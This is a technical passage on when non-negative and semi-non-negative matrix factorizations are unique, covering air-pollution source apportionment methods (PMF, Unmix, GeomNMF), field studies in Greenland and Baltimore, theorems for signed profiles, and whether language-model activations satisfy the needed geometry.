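In the steel-mill example, let $a$ be the mill and $b$ be traffic. The true traffic profile is (2, 1, 0) for lead, bromine and chromium. A positive $r$ would make the chromium entry negative, so $r$ cannot be positive. A negative $r$ adds chromium to the traffic profile and lowers the mill's weights. At $r = -1/3$, the mill's weight in the first sample reaches zero, so $r$ can go no lower. The traffic profile is then (2, 1, ⅓), the same mix as the mistaken profile (6, 3, 1). $L$ is the same for every $r$ from $-1/3$, which gives the mistaken profile, to 0, which gives the true one.

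Zeros in both factors can block steps in both directions, though Hopke describes this case as rare. A solution is not necessarily unique when no elementary step is possible, although Paatero and colleagues conclude that it is. For the samples (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), the zeros block every elementary step and so prevent gradual change, but two different factorizations still fit exactly, as Gillis pointed out.

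In the original PMF program, analysts explore the range of solutions by changing a setting called Fpeak. A positive Fpeak pushes the fit towards positive values of $r$, which gives profiles with more zeros and a wider cone. A negative Fpeak lowers the weights and narrows the cone around the data. When Fpeak is zero, the solution tends to fall in the middle of the range, because the program's penalty for negative entries also keeps entries away from zero.

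Anchor samples would select the narrowest cone, so they correspond to the negative end of this range. According to Hopke, however, positive values generally give more realistic results on real data. The analyst judges what is realistic, but this experience suggests that in air-pollution data, zeros are easier to find in the profiles than in the weights.

With noisy data, a rotation can go further than the exact algebra allows if a slightly worse fit is accepted, so a solution that looks unique at an Fpeak of zero can change considerably at another value. Hopke recommends plotting the fit against Fpeak, and reports that the highest value before the error rises sharply has typically given the most interpretable profiles. Paatero and colleagues, however, see no theoretical basis for any particular value unless the analyst already knows where the zeros are, and consider Fpeak most useful for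 showing how wide the range of solutions is. They also warn against reusing a value that worked in an earlier study, because the most important pollution events are often the unusual ones.

Analysts can also impose constraints directly. A study of Hong Kong's air found sulphate in almost every component, which seemed implausible. As Hopke recounts, the researchers reran the program with several sulphate entries pulled towards zero. The new profiles were more plausible and the fit was not significantly worse, so the choice between the two solutions rested on chemistry rather than on the measurements.

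The factorization becomes unique when enough zeros are known. Park, Spiegelman and Henry (2002), in *Bilinear estimation of pollution source profiles and amounts*, study conditions of this kind and show that their estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. One set of conditions requires at least $K-1$ zeros in each profile. Another requires every source to have a tracer pollutant, which is an anchor channel. Separability can therefore enter a least-squares analysis as an assumption the analyst makes about the channels. Jin, Spada and colleagues doubt that such assumptions often hold, since sources rarely emit exactly none of a pollutant.

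### Unmix and the edges of the cloud

Ronald Henry's Unmix gets the missing information from samples in the data where a source is absent or nearly absent. In the triangle picture, these samples lie along the edge opposite that source's corner. *EPA Unmix 6.0 Fundamentals & User Guide* (Norris, Vedantham and colleagues, 2007) describes how the program fits a line to each such edge and takes the points where the lines meet as the source profiles. With $K$ sources, the edges are flat surfaces, and $K-1$ of them meet at each corner.

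The corners can be found even if no sample lies at one. In the hexagon example, extending the three long edges gives the true triangle exactly, while a method that picks its corners from the samples would fail.

It is hard to know which edges to extend. Henry's condition requires at least $K-1$ samples on each face of the true simplex, but this count alone doesn't show which simplex is the true one. In the hexagon, the true triangle and the upside-down one both have two samples on each side. An edge is convincing as a side of the true triangle when many samples line up along it.

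Unmix returns no solution if the data don't support one, which Norris, Vedantham and colleagues consider an advantage. But it can't give individual readings different weights, and it sometimes finds fewer sources than PMF. Norris, Duvall and colleagues cite a 2010 recommendation to run both programs. Agreement between the results adds confidence because the methods are independent. If the results disagree, the recommendation is to prefer PMF only when the estimated profiles contain many zeros and at least one Unmix edge is poorly defined.

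The EPA plans no further updates to its PMF software, and the existing version of its Unmix software doesn't run on modern operating systems.

### Probabilistic separability

GeomNMF, by Jin, Spada and colleagues, again relies on separability but treats it as a property of the process that generates the samples. It makes two assumptions about the weights.

- **Stationarity and ergodicity.** The weights follow the same probability distribution throughout the study, with a finite mean, and their long-run averages settle at the expected values. Successive samples may depend on each other, and an extension allows regular daily or seasonal cycles.
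- **Probabilistic separability.** For each component $k$, there is a weight vector with only component $k$ present, $c_k e_k$, such that weights within any given distance of it, however small, occur with positive probability. Here $e_k$ has a one in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $c_k$ is a positive number.

So a long enough record must contain samples arbitrarily close to pure, though none has to be exactly pure. In one of their simulations, the weights follow mixtures of log-normal distributions, which never produce an exact zero but can produce arbitrarily small values. This assumption is more plausible than a minute in which every other source is off, but it is still strong. If a regional background always supplies at least 20% of the pollution, no other source can exceed 80%, however many samples are collected.

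### The source attribution matrix

Even a unique factorization leaves the scale of each component undetermined. Jin, Spada and colleagues therefore estimate the share of each pollutant that comes from each source:

$$\phi_{kj} = \frac{\mu_k H_{kj}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \mu_l H_{lj}}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the expected weight of component $k$. These shares form the source attribution matrix $\Phi$, and each of its columns sums to one. The EPA's PMF software reports a similar quantity as the "percent of species".

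The fraction does not depend on the units used for pollutants or components. Measuring pollutant $j$ in different units multiplies $H_{kj}$ by the same factor for every component, so the factor cancels. Counting traffic in thousands of cars instead of single cars multiplies traffic's profile by 1,000 and divides its expected weight by 1,000, so their product is unchanged. The fraction is therefore useful when a monitoring network measures gases in parts per billion and particles in micrograms, because the sum of a profile then has no physical meaning.

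But $\Phi$ doesn't remove the more serious ambiguity, the mixing of components. In the steel-mill example, traffic accounts for all of the lead under the true profiles but only 75% of it under the mistaken ones, whatever the units. Ruling out the mistaken profiles still requires separability.

The identifiability theorem applies to two non-negative factorizations, $WH$ and $\widetilde{W}\widetilde{H}$, of the same data with $K$ components. If both sets of weights satisfy the two assumptions, and $H$ or $\widetilde{H}$ has rank $K$, then both factorizations give the same $\Phi$, up to the order of the components. The proof follows the one for exact anchor samples, except that the samples need only approach each profile, not reach it. Matching profiles can then differ only in scale, which cancels in $\Phi$. As before, the theorem doesn't exclude other factorizations that violate the assumptions.

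### The algorithm

1. Divide each sample by the sum of its readings.
2. Compute the convex hull of the scaled samples, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, and list the samples at its corners.
3. From these, choose the $K$ samples that span the simplex with the largest volume. They are the estimated profiles.
4. Solve a linear system for the weights of every sample. In the practical version, raise any non-positive weights to a small positive number and rescale.
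5. Average the weights of each component over all samples to estimate $\mu_k$.
6. Insert the profiles and averages into the formula for $\Phi$.

Craig's simplex encloses the data, while GeomNMF's simplex has samples as its corners. The two nearly coincide if, for each source, there is a sample whose pollution comes almost entirely from that source. Otherwise, GeomNMF's simplex is too small and its source profiles are too similar to each other.

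Jin, Spada and colleagues prove that the estimated profiles and $\Phi$ converge to the true ones as the number of samples grows. Their theorem gives no rate, so it doesn't show whether 2,000 or 400,000 samples are enough. It also assumes that step 3 examines every set of corners, but in both field studies below, the researchers first reduced the candidates by clustering. For the Curtis Bay data they kept 120, which leaves 280,840 triangles to compare. In the simulations, these shortcuts were about as accurate as the full search wherever the researchers could run both.

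Noise is a greater concern, because the theory doesn't allow for a separate random error in each reading. It does allow errors that multiply a whole sample by one factor, such as dilution by wind, or a whole channel, such as a miscalibrated sensor. Jin, Spada and colleagues simulated random errors in each reading with three sources, eight pollutants and up to 500,000 samples. Small errors did little harm, but when they reached roughly 30%, the estimated profiles became less accurate as the sample size increased, and the error in $\Phi$ stopped falling. Noise can push a sample outside the true triangle, and a larger data set contains more of these outliers, which the algorithm can use as corners.

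### Six sources over Greenland

Summit Station stands 3,200 metres above sea level on the Greenland ice sheet, far from any source of pollution. Jin, Spada and colleagues analysed 2,025 days of measurements taken there between 2003 and 2016. They used ten of the 29 recorded elements. Copper, nickel, lead, sulphur and zinc in fine particles served as markers of human activity, and aluminium, calcium, chlorine, silicon and titanium in coarse particles served as markers of natural dust and sea spray. They reported six components.

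| Component | Largest attributions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% of zinc, 84% of copper | cities and industry |
| 2 | 93% of lead, 23% of nickel | smelters |
| 3 | 62% of nickel | ships |
| 4 | 92% of calcium, 87% of silicon, 82% of sulphur, 64% of aluminium | long-range mineral dust |
| 5 | 86% of chlorine | sea salt |
| 6 | 84% of titanium | titanium-rich dust |

Jin, Spada and colleagues had to choose the number of components themselves, because the theorem takes $K$ as given and adding components always improves the fit. They compared candidates on interpretability and on two measures of stability across 100 bootstrap resamples, which are data sets drawn at random, with repetition, from the original days. Rank stability is the probability that a pollutant keeps the same leading source in a resample, averaged over pollutants. It was 0.891 for six components and 0.872 for five.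 The coefficient of variation, which measures the relative spread of the attributions, slightly favoured five. They chose six because they gave priority to rank stability and because the five-component solution split lead between two mineral sources.

They then checked whether each component appears almost alone in any sample. Depending on the component, its share exceeds 80% in 0.1% to 0.8% of samples, or about 2 to 16 days. Even without the samples that serve as corners, each component's highest share is between 89% and 98%.

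This check is partly circular. The shares come from the fitted weights, which depend on corners the algorithm picked from the same data. A corner sample therefore counts as pure, whatever it really contains. In the earlier two-component example, where the purest samples were only 80% pure, a true share of 68% appears as 80% after fitting, so the data would pass this check even though the assumption is false. The check can detect an isolated corner. If a single faulty reading had created a corner, few other samples would probably lie near it, so the high shares among the remaining samples are some evidence against this kind of error.

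Some of the apparent purity could also come from measurement error, because noise can push a reading down to zero and make a sample look as if it lacked an element completely. Nickel was below the detection limit on up to 40% of days, and about 10% of the silicon, titanium and lead readings were negative. Jin, Spada and colleagues kept positive readings below the limit as measured, and replaced zero or negative ones with the smallest positive value for that element.

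The comparison with other methods doesn't settle which solution is right.

| Method | Rank stability (higher is better) | Error in reproducing the data (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GeomNMF | 0.891 | 0.272 |
| Greedy search for the largest simplex | 0.889 | 0.275 |
| Least-squares NMF | 0.915 | 0.264 |
| Least-squares NMF with a penalty | 0.905 | 0.300 |
| ESAT, a newer implementation of PMF | 0.713 | 0.668 |

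Ordinary least squares does best on both measures. ESAT does badly on both, but the error column isn't a fair test of it, because ESAT minimizes an error weighted by uncertainty and the table reports an unweighted one. Jin, Spada and colleagues still prefer GeomNMF, mainly for chemical reasons. Least squares separated aluminium from calcium and silicon, although all three are typical of mineral dust, and combined fine lead with coarse titanium. Changing the penalty also shifted its attributions by much more than their bootstrap uncertainty. This sensitivity is a fair criticism of least squares, and it shows that a narrow bootstrap interval isn't evidence of uniqueness.

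GeomNMF's own solution also contains an odd result. It attributes 82% of fine sulphur, one of the five markers of human activity, to the mineral dust component. The researchers suggest that the dust picked up a coating of sulphate on its way to Greenland, which is plausible, but a mixture of two true components could produce the same result.

For outside evidence, the researchers used a weather model to trace the air at Summit back seven days, and mapped where it had been before each component reached its top 1% of values. The smelter component pointed to regions with known smelters in northern Europe and Russia, the ship component to Arctic and Atlantic shipping routes, and the sea salt component to the North Atlantic. The titanium component pointed to the Canadian Shield, an area of exposed titanium-bearing rock that nobody had previously reported as a source for Greenland. These matches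 are informative because the factorization used no wind data. However, the city and smelter components share some regions, and the researchers describe the geographic attributions as interpretive.

### Three components in Curtis Bay

The Curtis Bay study provides stronger outside checks, because the suspected source is next door and a camera filmed it. Jin, Salmerón and colleagues applied GeomNMF to their one-minute records from Baltimore, and again chose $K$ by stability and interpretability. Rank stability was 0.923 for three components, 0.859 for four and 0.833 for five. The larger models mostly split existing components without adding a recognizable new source.

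We call the three components dust (which accounts for most of the fine and coarse particles), traffic (which accounts for most of the carbon monoxide) and large particles. The estimate that dust accounts for 70% of the coarse particles is very uncertain, with a standard error of 31 percentage points.

The attributions for soot need particular caution. Multiplying a channel by a constant doesn't change $\Phi$, but adding a constant does. The lowest soot reading was −10.71 micrograms per cubic metre and the mean was 0.8, so shifting the lowest reading to zero raised the mean to about 11.5. The added constant therefore makes up about 93% of the channel's total. The reported split, 30% of soot from the dust component and 68% from traffic, mostly reflects how the algorithm divided up this constant.

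To compare the weights with wind direction and bulldozer activity, Jin, Salmerón and colleagues used regressions that adjusted for weather, time of day, location and nitric oxide, which served as an indicator of local combustion. The results fit the proposed names well:

- **Dust** rose when bulldozers were visible and when the wind blew from the terminal.
- **Large particles** rose mainly when both happened together. This makes physical sense, because something has to throw heavy particles into the air and the wind then has to carry them to the monitor.
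- **Traffic** fell when the wind blew from the terminal, and peaked at around 7 to 8 on weekday mornings.

Traffic counts showed the same morning peak as the traffic component, although the researchers collected the counts in 2025 and the pollution data in 2022 and 2023. The counts also had an afternoon peak that the component lacked. The researchers attribute the missing peak to daily changes in how the lower atmosphere mixes.

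An accident on February 3, 2023 provided another test, when a bulldozer got stuck on a coal pile for more than three hours. During the recovery, workers spun its tracks and switched off the water sprays that normally suppress dust. The dust and large-particle components were clearly higher than during the same hours on the days before and after, while the traffic component showed no overall increase. The spikes were pronounced at a monitor 0.33 kilometres from the centre of the terminal and much weaker at one 1.22 kilometres away.

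The attributions also stayed close to the original ones when the researchers removed the 30 largest readings of each pollutant, scaled the channels differently or left out the two least certain pollutants. Adding random errors of the size reported for each sensor, up to 35%, had little effect on the solution. However, that test can't show whether the noise already in the readings had moved the corners away from the true profiles.

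PMF did not provide a usable comparison. The EPA's program ran out of memory on a subset of 60,000 records and often failed to converge on smaller subsets. ESAT couldn't fit the full data set. XRAY, another geometric algorithm, gave very similar attributions, but it also selects samples as corners, so it would make the same mistake if the purest samples were mixtures.

The wind and bulldozer results are good evidence that the coal terminal contributes to the pollution, but weaker evidence that the decomposition is exactly right. Individual pollutants showed the same patterns as the components that dominate them, so much of this evidence was available without factorization. A component that was 80% terminal dust and 20% regional background would also rise with the bulldozers and the wind. Jin, Salmerón and colleagues think their dust component probably contains some regional background, which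 these sensors can't distinguish from the terminal's fine particles.

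## Does the argument require non-negative data?

The proof that anchor samples fix the profiles requires non-negative weights, but the profiles can have any sign, so negative numbers in the data are not an obstacle in themselves. However, air-pollution analysts rely on non-negative profiles to limit how wide the cone can be and to make it safe to divide a sample by its sum. Signed profiles do neither. Signed data can also surround the origin, in which case the cone has no corners.

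### Where sign enters the proof

Samples lie in the cone of the profiles because the weights are non-negative. An anchor sample points in the same direction as its profile, rather than the opposite one, because its only nonzero weight is positive. Each profile is an extreme ray because non-negative coefficients that add up to zero must all be zero. If the weights could be negative, samples could fall anywhere in the space spanned by the profiles, and there would be no extreme rays to find.

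For anchor channels, the transposed proof needs non-negative profiles but allows weights of any sign. Several other NMF results need both the profiles and the weights to be non-negative.

| Result | Non-negative weights | Non-negative profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor samples fix the profiles | needed | not needed |
| Anchor channels fix the weights | not needed | needed |
| Plain NMF is unique if both factors are sufficiently scattered | needed | needed |
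| Gillis and Rajkó's theorem for a single profile | needed | needed |
| Minimum volume, with each sample's weights summing to one | needed | not needed |

Barbarino and colleagues drop the non-negativity constraint on the profiles from their minimum-volume problem, partly because most identifiability proofs don't use it. They add that such models are called NMF for historical reasons, and that "semi-NMF" would be more accurate.

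### Why plain semi-NMF is never unique

In plain NMF, zeros in the profiles mean the true cone touches the boundary of the non-negative region, which limits how far it can widen. Semi-NMF has no such boundary, so a slightly wider cone always fits the data too.

Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, give an explicit construction. Let $\bar h$ be the average of the $K$ profiles and $s_i$ the sum of the weights in sample $i$. For any $\alpha > 0$, push each profile away from the average and make the weights more even:

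$$h_k' = h_k + \alpha\,(h_k - \bar h), \qquad W_{ik}' = \frac{W_{ik} + \alpha s_i/K}{1+\alpha}$$

The product $WH$ stays the same, and the new weights are still non-negative. For example, with profiles (1, −1) and (1, 2), a sample with weights (2, 1) is (3, 0). Setting $\alpha = 1$ changes the profiles to (1, −2.5) and (1, 3.5) and the weights to (1.75, 1.25), but the sample is still (3, 0). So for $K \ge 2$, plain semi-NMF has infinitely many exact solutions whenever it has one.

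Anchor samples don't prevent this. The pure sample (1, −1) has weights (1, 0) under the true profiles and (0.75, 0.25) under the wider ones. As in plain NMF, the analyst needs a selection rule, such as separability or minimum volume, to reject the wider solution. Without one, the result depends on the algorithm's starting point and any added constraints, such as sparse profiles.

Vu Thanh and colleagues restore an outer boundary by requiring every profile entry to lie in a given range, such as 1 to 5 for film ratings, and each sample's weights to sum to one. Entries at either end of the range then serve the same purpose as zeros in plain NMF. The factorization is unique if there are enough of these entries, suitably placed, and the weights are sufficiently scattered. The range can include negative numbers. If the range is unknown, they suggest using the smallest and largest observed values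 of each channel, but this excludes the true profiles if any of them extends beyond the data.

### A theorem for signed profiles

The minimum-volume theorem allows signed profiles, but it assumes that each sample's weights sum to one. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, prove the version that instead scales each component's weights to sum to one, which doesn't restrict the data:

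$$\min_{W,\,H} \ \det(HH^{\top}) \quad \text{such that} \quad Y = WH,\quad W \ge 0,\quad \textstyle\sum_i W_{ik} = 1 \text{ for every component } k$$

The theorem states that if $W$ is sufficiently scattered and $H$ has rank $K$, every solution of this problem is the true factorization, up to order and scale. The entries of the profiles can have any sign, and none need to be zero.

To prove it, we scale the true weights so that they meet the constraint, and let $\widehat W$ and $\widehat H$ be any other factorization that meets it.

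1. Both sets of weights have rank $K$ and span the same space, so $\widehat W = WA$ and $\widehat H = A^{-1}H$ for some invertible matrix $A$ with columns $a_1, \dots, a_K$.
2. Each component's weights sum to one in both factorizations, so the entries of each $a_k$ also sum to one.
3. Since $\widehat W$ is non-negative, $a_k$ has a non-negative inner product with every row of $W$, and therefore with everything in $\mathrm{cone}(W)$. Because $W$ is sufficiently scattered, that cone contains $\mathcal{C}$, the set of all fairly even mixtures. A vector can have a non-negative inner product with everything in $\mathcal{C}$ only if its length is at most the sum of its entries. So each $a_k$ has length at most 1.
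4. By Hadamard's inequality, the absolute value of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its columns. So $|\det A| \le 1$.
5. Since $\det(\widehat H \widehat H^{\top}) = \det(HH^{\top})/(\det A)^2$, the rival's determinant is at least as large as the true one. The two are equal only if every $a_k$ has length exactly 1. The second part of the sufficiently scattered condition then forces each $a_k$ to lie along an axis, so $A$ only reorders the components.

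The only properties of the profiles that this proof uses are the rank of $H$ and the determinant of $HH^{\top}$, so their signs don't matter. With the new constraint, the determinant no longer measures the volume of a simplex around the data, but minimizing it still maximizes the spread of the weights. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, the wider profiles gave more even weights, which the criterion penalizes.

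In the 2017 paper, Fu and colleagues also ran a noise-free simulation with 200-by-200 matrices and random weights, 35% of which were set to zero. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated weights for five components.

| True profiles | Plain NMF | Minimum volume, weights sum to one per sample | New criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative, with zeros | 0.00005 | 0.00000001 | below $10^{-16}$ |
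| Non-negative, no zeros | 0.015 | below $10^{-8}$ | below $10^{-16}$ |
| Random, both signs | 0.75 | 1.04 | below $10^{-16}$ |

Only the new criterion recovers the weights when the profiles have both signs. This confirms the theorem but doesn't show how well the method works on real data. When the data are noisy, analysts have to balance the determinant against the fitting error, and their choice affects the answer. The noise bounds of Barbarino and colleagues don't cover this case, because they require each sample's weights to sum to one. The theorem also requires rank $K$, so it doesn't apply to layers with more components than dimensions.

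### Scaling signed samples

Successive projection and GeomNMF first divide each sample by its sum, which can be zero or negative if the profiles have negative entries. For example, a pure sample of a component with profile (1, −1) sums to zero.

Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this problem but creates another.

| Sample | Weights | Divided by sum of absolute values | Divided by first channel |
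|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (1, −1) |
| (3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (0.33, 0.67) | (1, 2) |

With absolute values, the mixed sample becomes the longest of the three, so successive projection would select it first and report it as a profile. Dividing by the first channel works, because the three samples then lie on a straight line with the mixture between the two pure samples.

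The first channel works because it is positive in every sample. More generally, an analyst can divide each sample $y_i$ by its inner product with a fixed vector $z$, provided that

$$z \cdot y_i > 0 \quad \text{for every sample } y_i \ne 0$$

The half-space condition requires that some flat surface through the origin have all the non-zero samples strictly on one side, so their cone has a tip. Non-negative data always satisfy this condition because a vector of ones has a positive inner product with every non-zero sample. Dividing a sample by that inner product is the same as dividing it by the sum of its entries. For signed data, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) shows how to check the condition efficiently, using a linear program to search for a vector $z$ with $z \cdot y_i \ge 1$ for every non-zero sample $y_i$.

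For the scaled weights to be non-negative and sum to one, $z$ must also have a positive inner product with every true profile. Anchor samples guarantee this because they are positive multiples of the profiles. Without them, $z$ could have a positive inner product with every sample but not with a profile that lies outside the samples' cone.

### When the corners vanish

Now add a third component with the profile (−1, 0). The three profiles surround the origin, because

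$$2\,(1, -1) + 1\,(1, 2) + 3\,(-1, 0) = (0, 0)$$

Their cone is the whole plane, so no direction is a corner. For example, the profile (1, −1) is now the sum of (1, 0) and (0, −1), which are both in the cone. Pure samples of all three components wouldn't help, because the profiles (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) can reproduce any data in the plane just as well. The weights are ambiguous too, because adding 2, 1 and 3 units of the three components to any sample leaves its readings unchanged.

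An extra channel that recorded one unit from each component could solve the problem. The profiles would then be (1, −1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). They would still contain negative entries, but they would be linearly independent and all lie on one side of a plane, so the cone would have three corners again.

### The cost of non-negative weights

Gillis and Kumar show that requiring non-negative weights adds at most one component. Given an approximation with $K-1$ profiles and weights of any sign, we can add a profile equal to minus the sum of the others. The $K$ profiles then sum to zero, so raising all of a sample's weights by the same amount doesn't change its approximated readings. Raising them until none is negative gives a semi-NMF with $K$ components.

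The best semi-NMF with 100 components therefore fits at least as well as the best unconstrained factorization with 99, so a good fit is little evidence that activations consist of parts that only add. However, finding the best semi-NMF is NP-hard even for a single component, and an algorithm may return a worse fit.

Data of rank $r$ have an exact semi-NMF with $r$ components if and only if they satisfy the half-space condition, and otherwise they need $r+1$. The condition is necessary because the profiles in an $r$-component factorization must be linearly independent, so some vector $z$ has an inner product of 1 with each of them. The inner product of $z$ with a sample is then the sum of that sample's weights, which is positive unless the sample is zero.

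The linear program therefore also tests the model. If noise-free data fail the half-space condition, they can't have come from linearly independent profiles with non-negative weights. The $r+1$ profiles that do fit are linearly dependent, as in the example with (−1, 0), so the theorem for signed profiles doesn't apply.

Large sets of random data almost never lie in one half-space. For ten random directions in a plane, the chance is about 2%, and in any fixed number of dimensions it approaches zero as samples are added. Real activations are not random directions, so whether they meet this condition is an empirical question.

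Data on the boundary of a half-space cause a different problem. Gillis and Kumar give the samples (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Two components with profiles (1, δ) and (−1, δ) fit these as closely as desired if δ is small enough, but no two components fit exactly. As δ shrinks, the profiles become nearly opposite, and the weights needed for the third sample grow without limit. Large weights on nearly opposite profiles in a fitted semi-NMF are therefore a warning sign of this problem.

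### How preprocessing changes the geometry

Researchers often transform data before factoring them. The effect of the transformation depends on whether the method looks for the corners of a cone, where the total weight can vary between samples, or the corners of a simplex, where each sample's weights sum to one.

| Operation | Corners of a cone | Corners of a simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each channel by a positive constant | kept | kept |
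| Subtract the average sample (centring) | lost | kept |
| Scale every sample to length 1 | kept | lost |
| Add a constant to every entry | altered | kept |
| Split into positive and negative parts | usually altered | usually altered |

**Centring.** Subtracting each channel's mean is standard practice before principal component analysis, as *Generalized Low Rank Models* (2014) notes. But centred data can never satisfy the half-space condition, unless all the samples are identical. If $\bar y$ is the average sample, then for any vector $z$

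$$\sum_i z \cdot (y_i - \bar y) = z \cdot \sum_i (y_i - \bar y) = 0$$

These inner products sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. The centred samples also sum to zero, so the negative of each one is the sum of all the others and lies in the cone too. The cone is therefore the entire space that the centred samples span, and it has no corners. Centring air-pollution data would remove their corners in the same way, even if every source had a perfect anchor sample.

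If each sample's weights sum to one, the simplex survives, because

$$y_i - \bar y = \sum_k W_{ik}\,(h_k - \bar y)$$

Centring the data shifts every profile by the same amount and leaves the weights unchanged, so the simplex moves without changing shape. Vu Thanh and colleagues centre their data because it makes their algorithm converge faster. However, the shifted profiles are linearly dependent, so $\det(HH^{\top})$ is zero for the true solution. Adding a channel of ones to the centred data removes this dependence.

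If the weights don't sum to one but the raw data satisfy the half-space condition with a suitable $z$, dividing each sample $y_i$ by $z \cdot y_i$ gives weights that sum to one. The division has to come before centring, because no suitable $z$ exists for centred data.

In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) prove a uniqueness theorem for an autoencoder with non-negative hidden units. Its encoder and decoder are linear apart from a constant offset, which allows for shifts. The autoencoder must reconstruct the data exactly while keeping the squared activity and the squared network weights as small as possible. They show that every hidden unit responds to at most one true component, and every component has at least one unit, if and only if the centred weights of the components spread widely enough to enclose a certain ellipsoid, apart from a technical condition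 for borderline cases.

Dorrell and colleagues describe this as the first necessary and sufficient condition for a form of semi-NMF. Unlike the sufficiently scattered condition, it depends on the profiles as well as the weights. In one of their simulations, the autoencoder separated two components when their profiles were at right angles but mixed them when the profiles pointed partly in opposite directions. In another, it separated two components only when their profiles were partly aligned. The theorem assumes linearly independent profiles and doesn't cover SAEs, which have a different encoder and penalty.

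Scaling every sample to length 1 puts them all on a sphere. An average of different points on a sphere lies inside it, so no sample is an average of the others, and every distinct sample is a corner of the convex hull. GeomNMF would then find every distinct sample as a candidate corner. Successive projection starts with the longest sample, so it would have no basis for its first choice when all the lengths are equal.

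Scaling each sample to length 1 doesn't change the cone, because the sample keeps its direction. If the half-space condition holds, dividing each scaled sample $y_i$ by $z \cdot y_i$ moves the samples from the sphere onto a hyperplane and restores the simplex. But centring the data before scaling destroys the corners of both the cone and the simplex.

An analyst can make signed data non-negative by adding a constant $c$ to every entry. This adds a component that has the same value in every channel and is active in every sample. If each sample's weights sum to one, the analyst can account for the constant by replacing each profile $h_k$ with $h_k + c$. Otherwise, the shift can create false corners.

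Suppose two components have the profiles (1, −1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). One sample contains neither component, two contain one component each, and the fourth contains both. The readings are (0, 0, 0), (1, −1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), and their cone has two extreme rays, which are the true profiles. Adding 1 to every entry gives (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 1), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 2, 1). The third channel is now always 1 and the samples form a parallelogram in the other two, so the cone has four extreme rays, one for each sample, including the sample with neither component and the sample with both.

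*Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values* (Green and Bailey, 2023) avoids the extra component by adding the same fixed constant to the model as to the data. The constants cancel in the error, so the algorithm still fits the original data. The method is for astronomical measurements, where the true signal is non-negative and only noise makes readings negative. Setting those readings to zero causes a bias. In a test with 500 simulated spectra, the resulting profiles had a positive background where the true signal was almost zero. But the method keeps the profiles non-negative, so it isn't suitable for activations whose negative values carry information.

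Another option is to replace each channel with two, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part. This makes the data non-negative, but the split is not linear. With the positive parts of both channels listed first, the profiles (1, −1) and (1, 2) become (1, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 0, 0), while their sum, (2, 1), becomes (2, 1, 0, 0). No non-negative combination of the split profiles gives this sample, because its last entry is zero, which rules out the first profile, and it isn't a multiple of the second. The split mixtures of these two components generate a cone with three extreme rays instead of two. Splitting fails here because the components partly cancel in the second channel. It is exact only if active components never have opposite signs in the same channel.

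## Do activation vectors form a cone whose corners can be found?

For the corners of a cone to identify components, the activations must satisfy the half-space condition and few samples can lie at the corners. ReLU activations always satisfy the half-space condition because a ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Evidence suggests that other activations may satisfy it too, but nobody seems to have published a direct test. The second requirement is harder to meet, because in hundreds of dimensions almost every sample can be a corner.

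### Signs depend on the layer

Many image-recognition networks use ReLU, so their activations are non-negative. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, could therefore apply plain NMF to activations from two families of these networks, VGG and ResNet.

GPT-2 and Pythia, two older families of language models, use GELU instead, which multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Its output never falls below about −0.17, and the output of SiLU, a similar function, never falls below about −0.28. Together, these small negative values can still outweigh the positive ones. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. If 2,900 of them were at −0.1 and the other 172 averaged 1.5, their sum would be −32, and dividing by it would reverse the sample's direction. Some other vector $z$ might still have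 a positive inner product with every sample, but researchers would have to check.

Most recent language models use a gated MLP. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the usual formula, in which the activations for an input vector $x$ are

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second factor can have any sign, so the product can too. If a neuron's gate input is 2 and its second factor is −3, its activation is about −5.3. The residual stream also takes both signs, because it adds up the outputs of all earlier blocks.

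| Activations | Signs | Natural axes | Half-space condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ReLU | zero or positive | yes | always holds |
| After GELU or SiLU | positive or slightly negative | yes | needs checking |
| Gated MLP neurons | both | yes, but with arbitrary signs | needs checking |
| Residual stream | both | no | needs checking |

### Which axes are natural

Whether data are non-negative depends on the axes. For example, rotating the plane by a quarter-turn moves the samples (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

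The network fixes the axes for MLP neurons because it applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons changes the computation. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, which gives (1.41, 0), then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1).

However, the sign of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of the neuron's row in $W_{\text{up}}$ and of its outgoing weights reverses the activation but leaves the network's output unchanged.

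The residual stream has no natural axes. In the models that Sun and colleagues describe, each block first divides the stream's vector by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant, which the next weight matrix can absorb. The stream could therefore be rotated, and the weight matrices adjusted to match, without changing the model's output. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) makes the same point, objecting to dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

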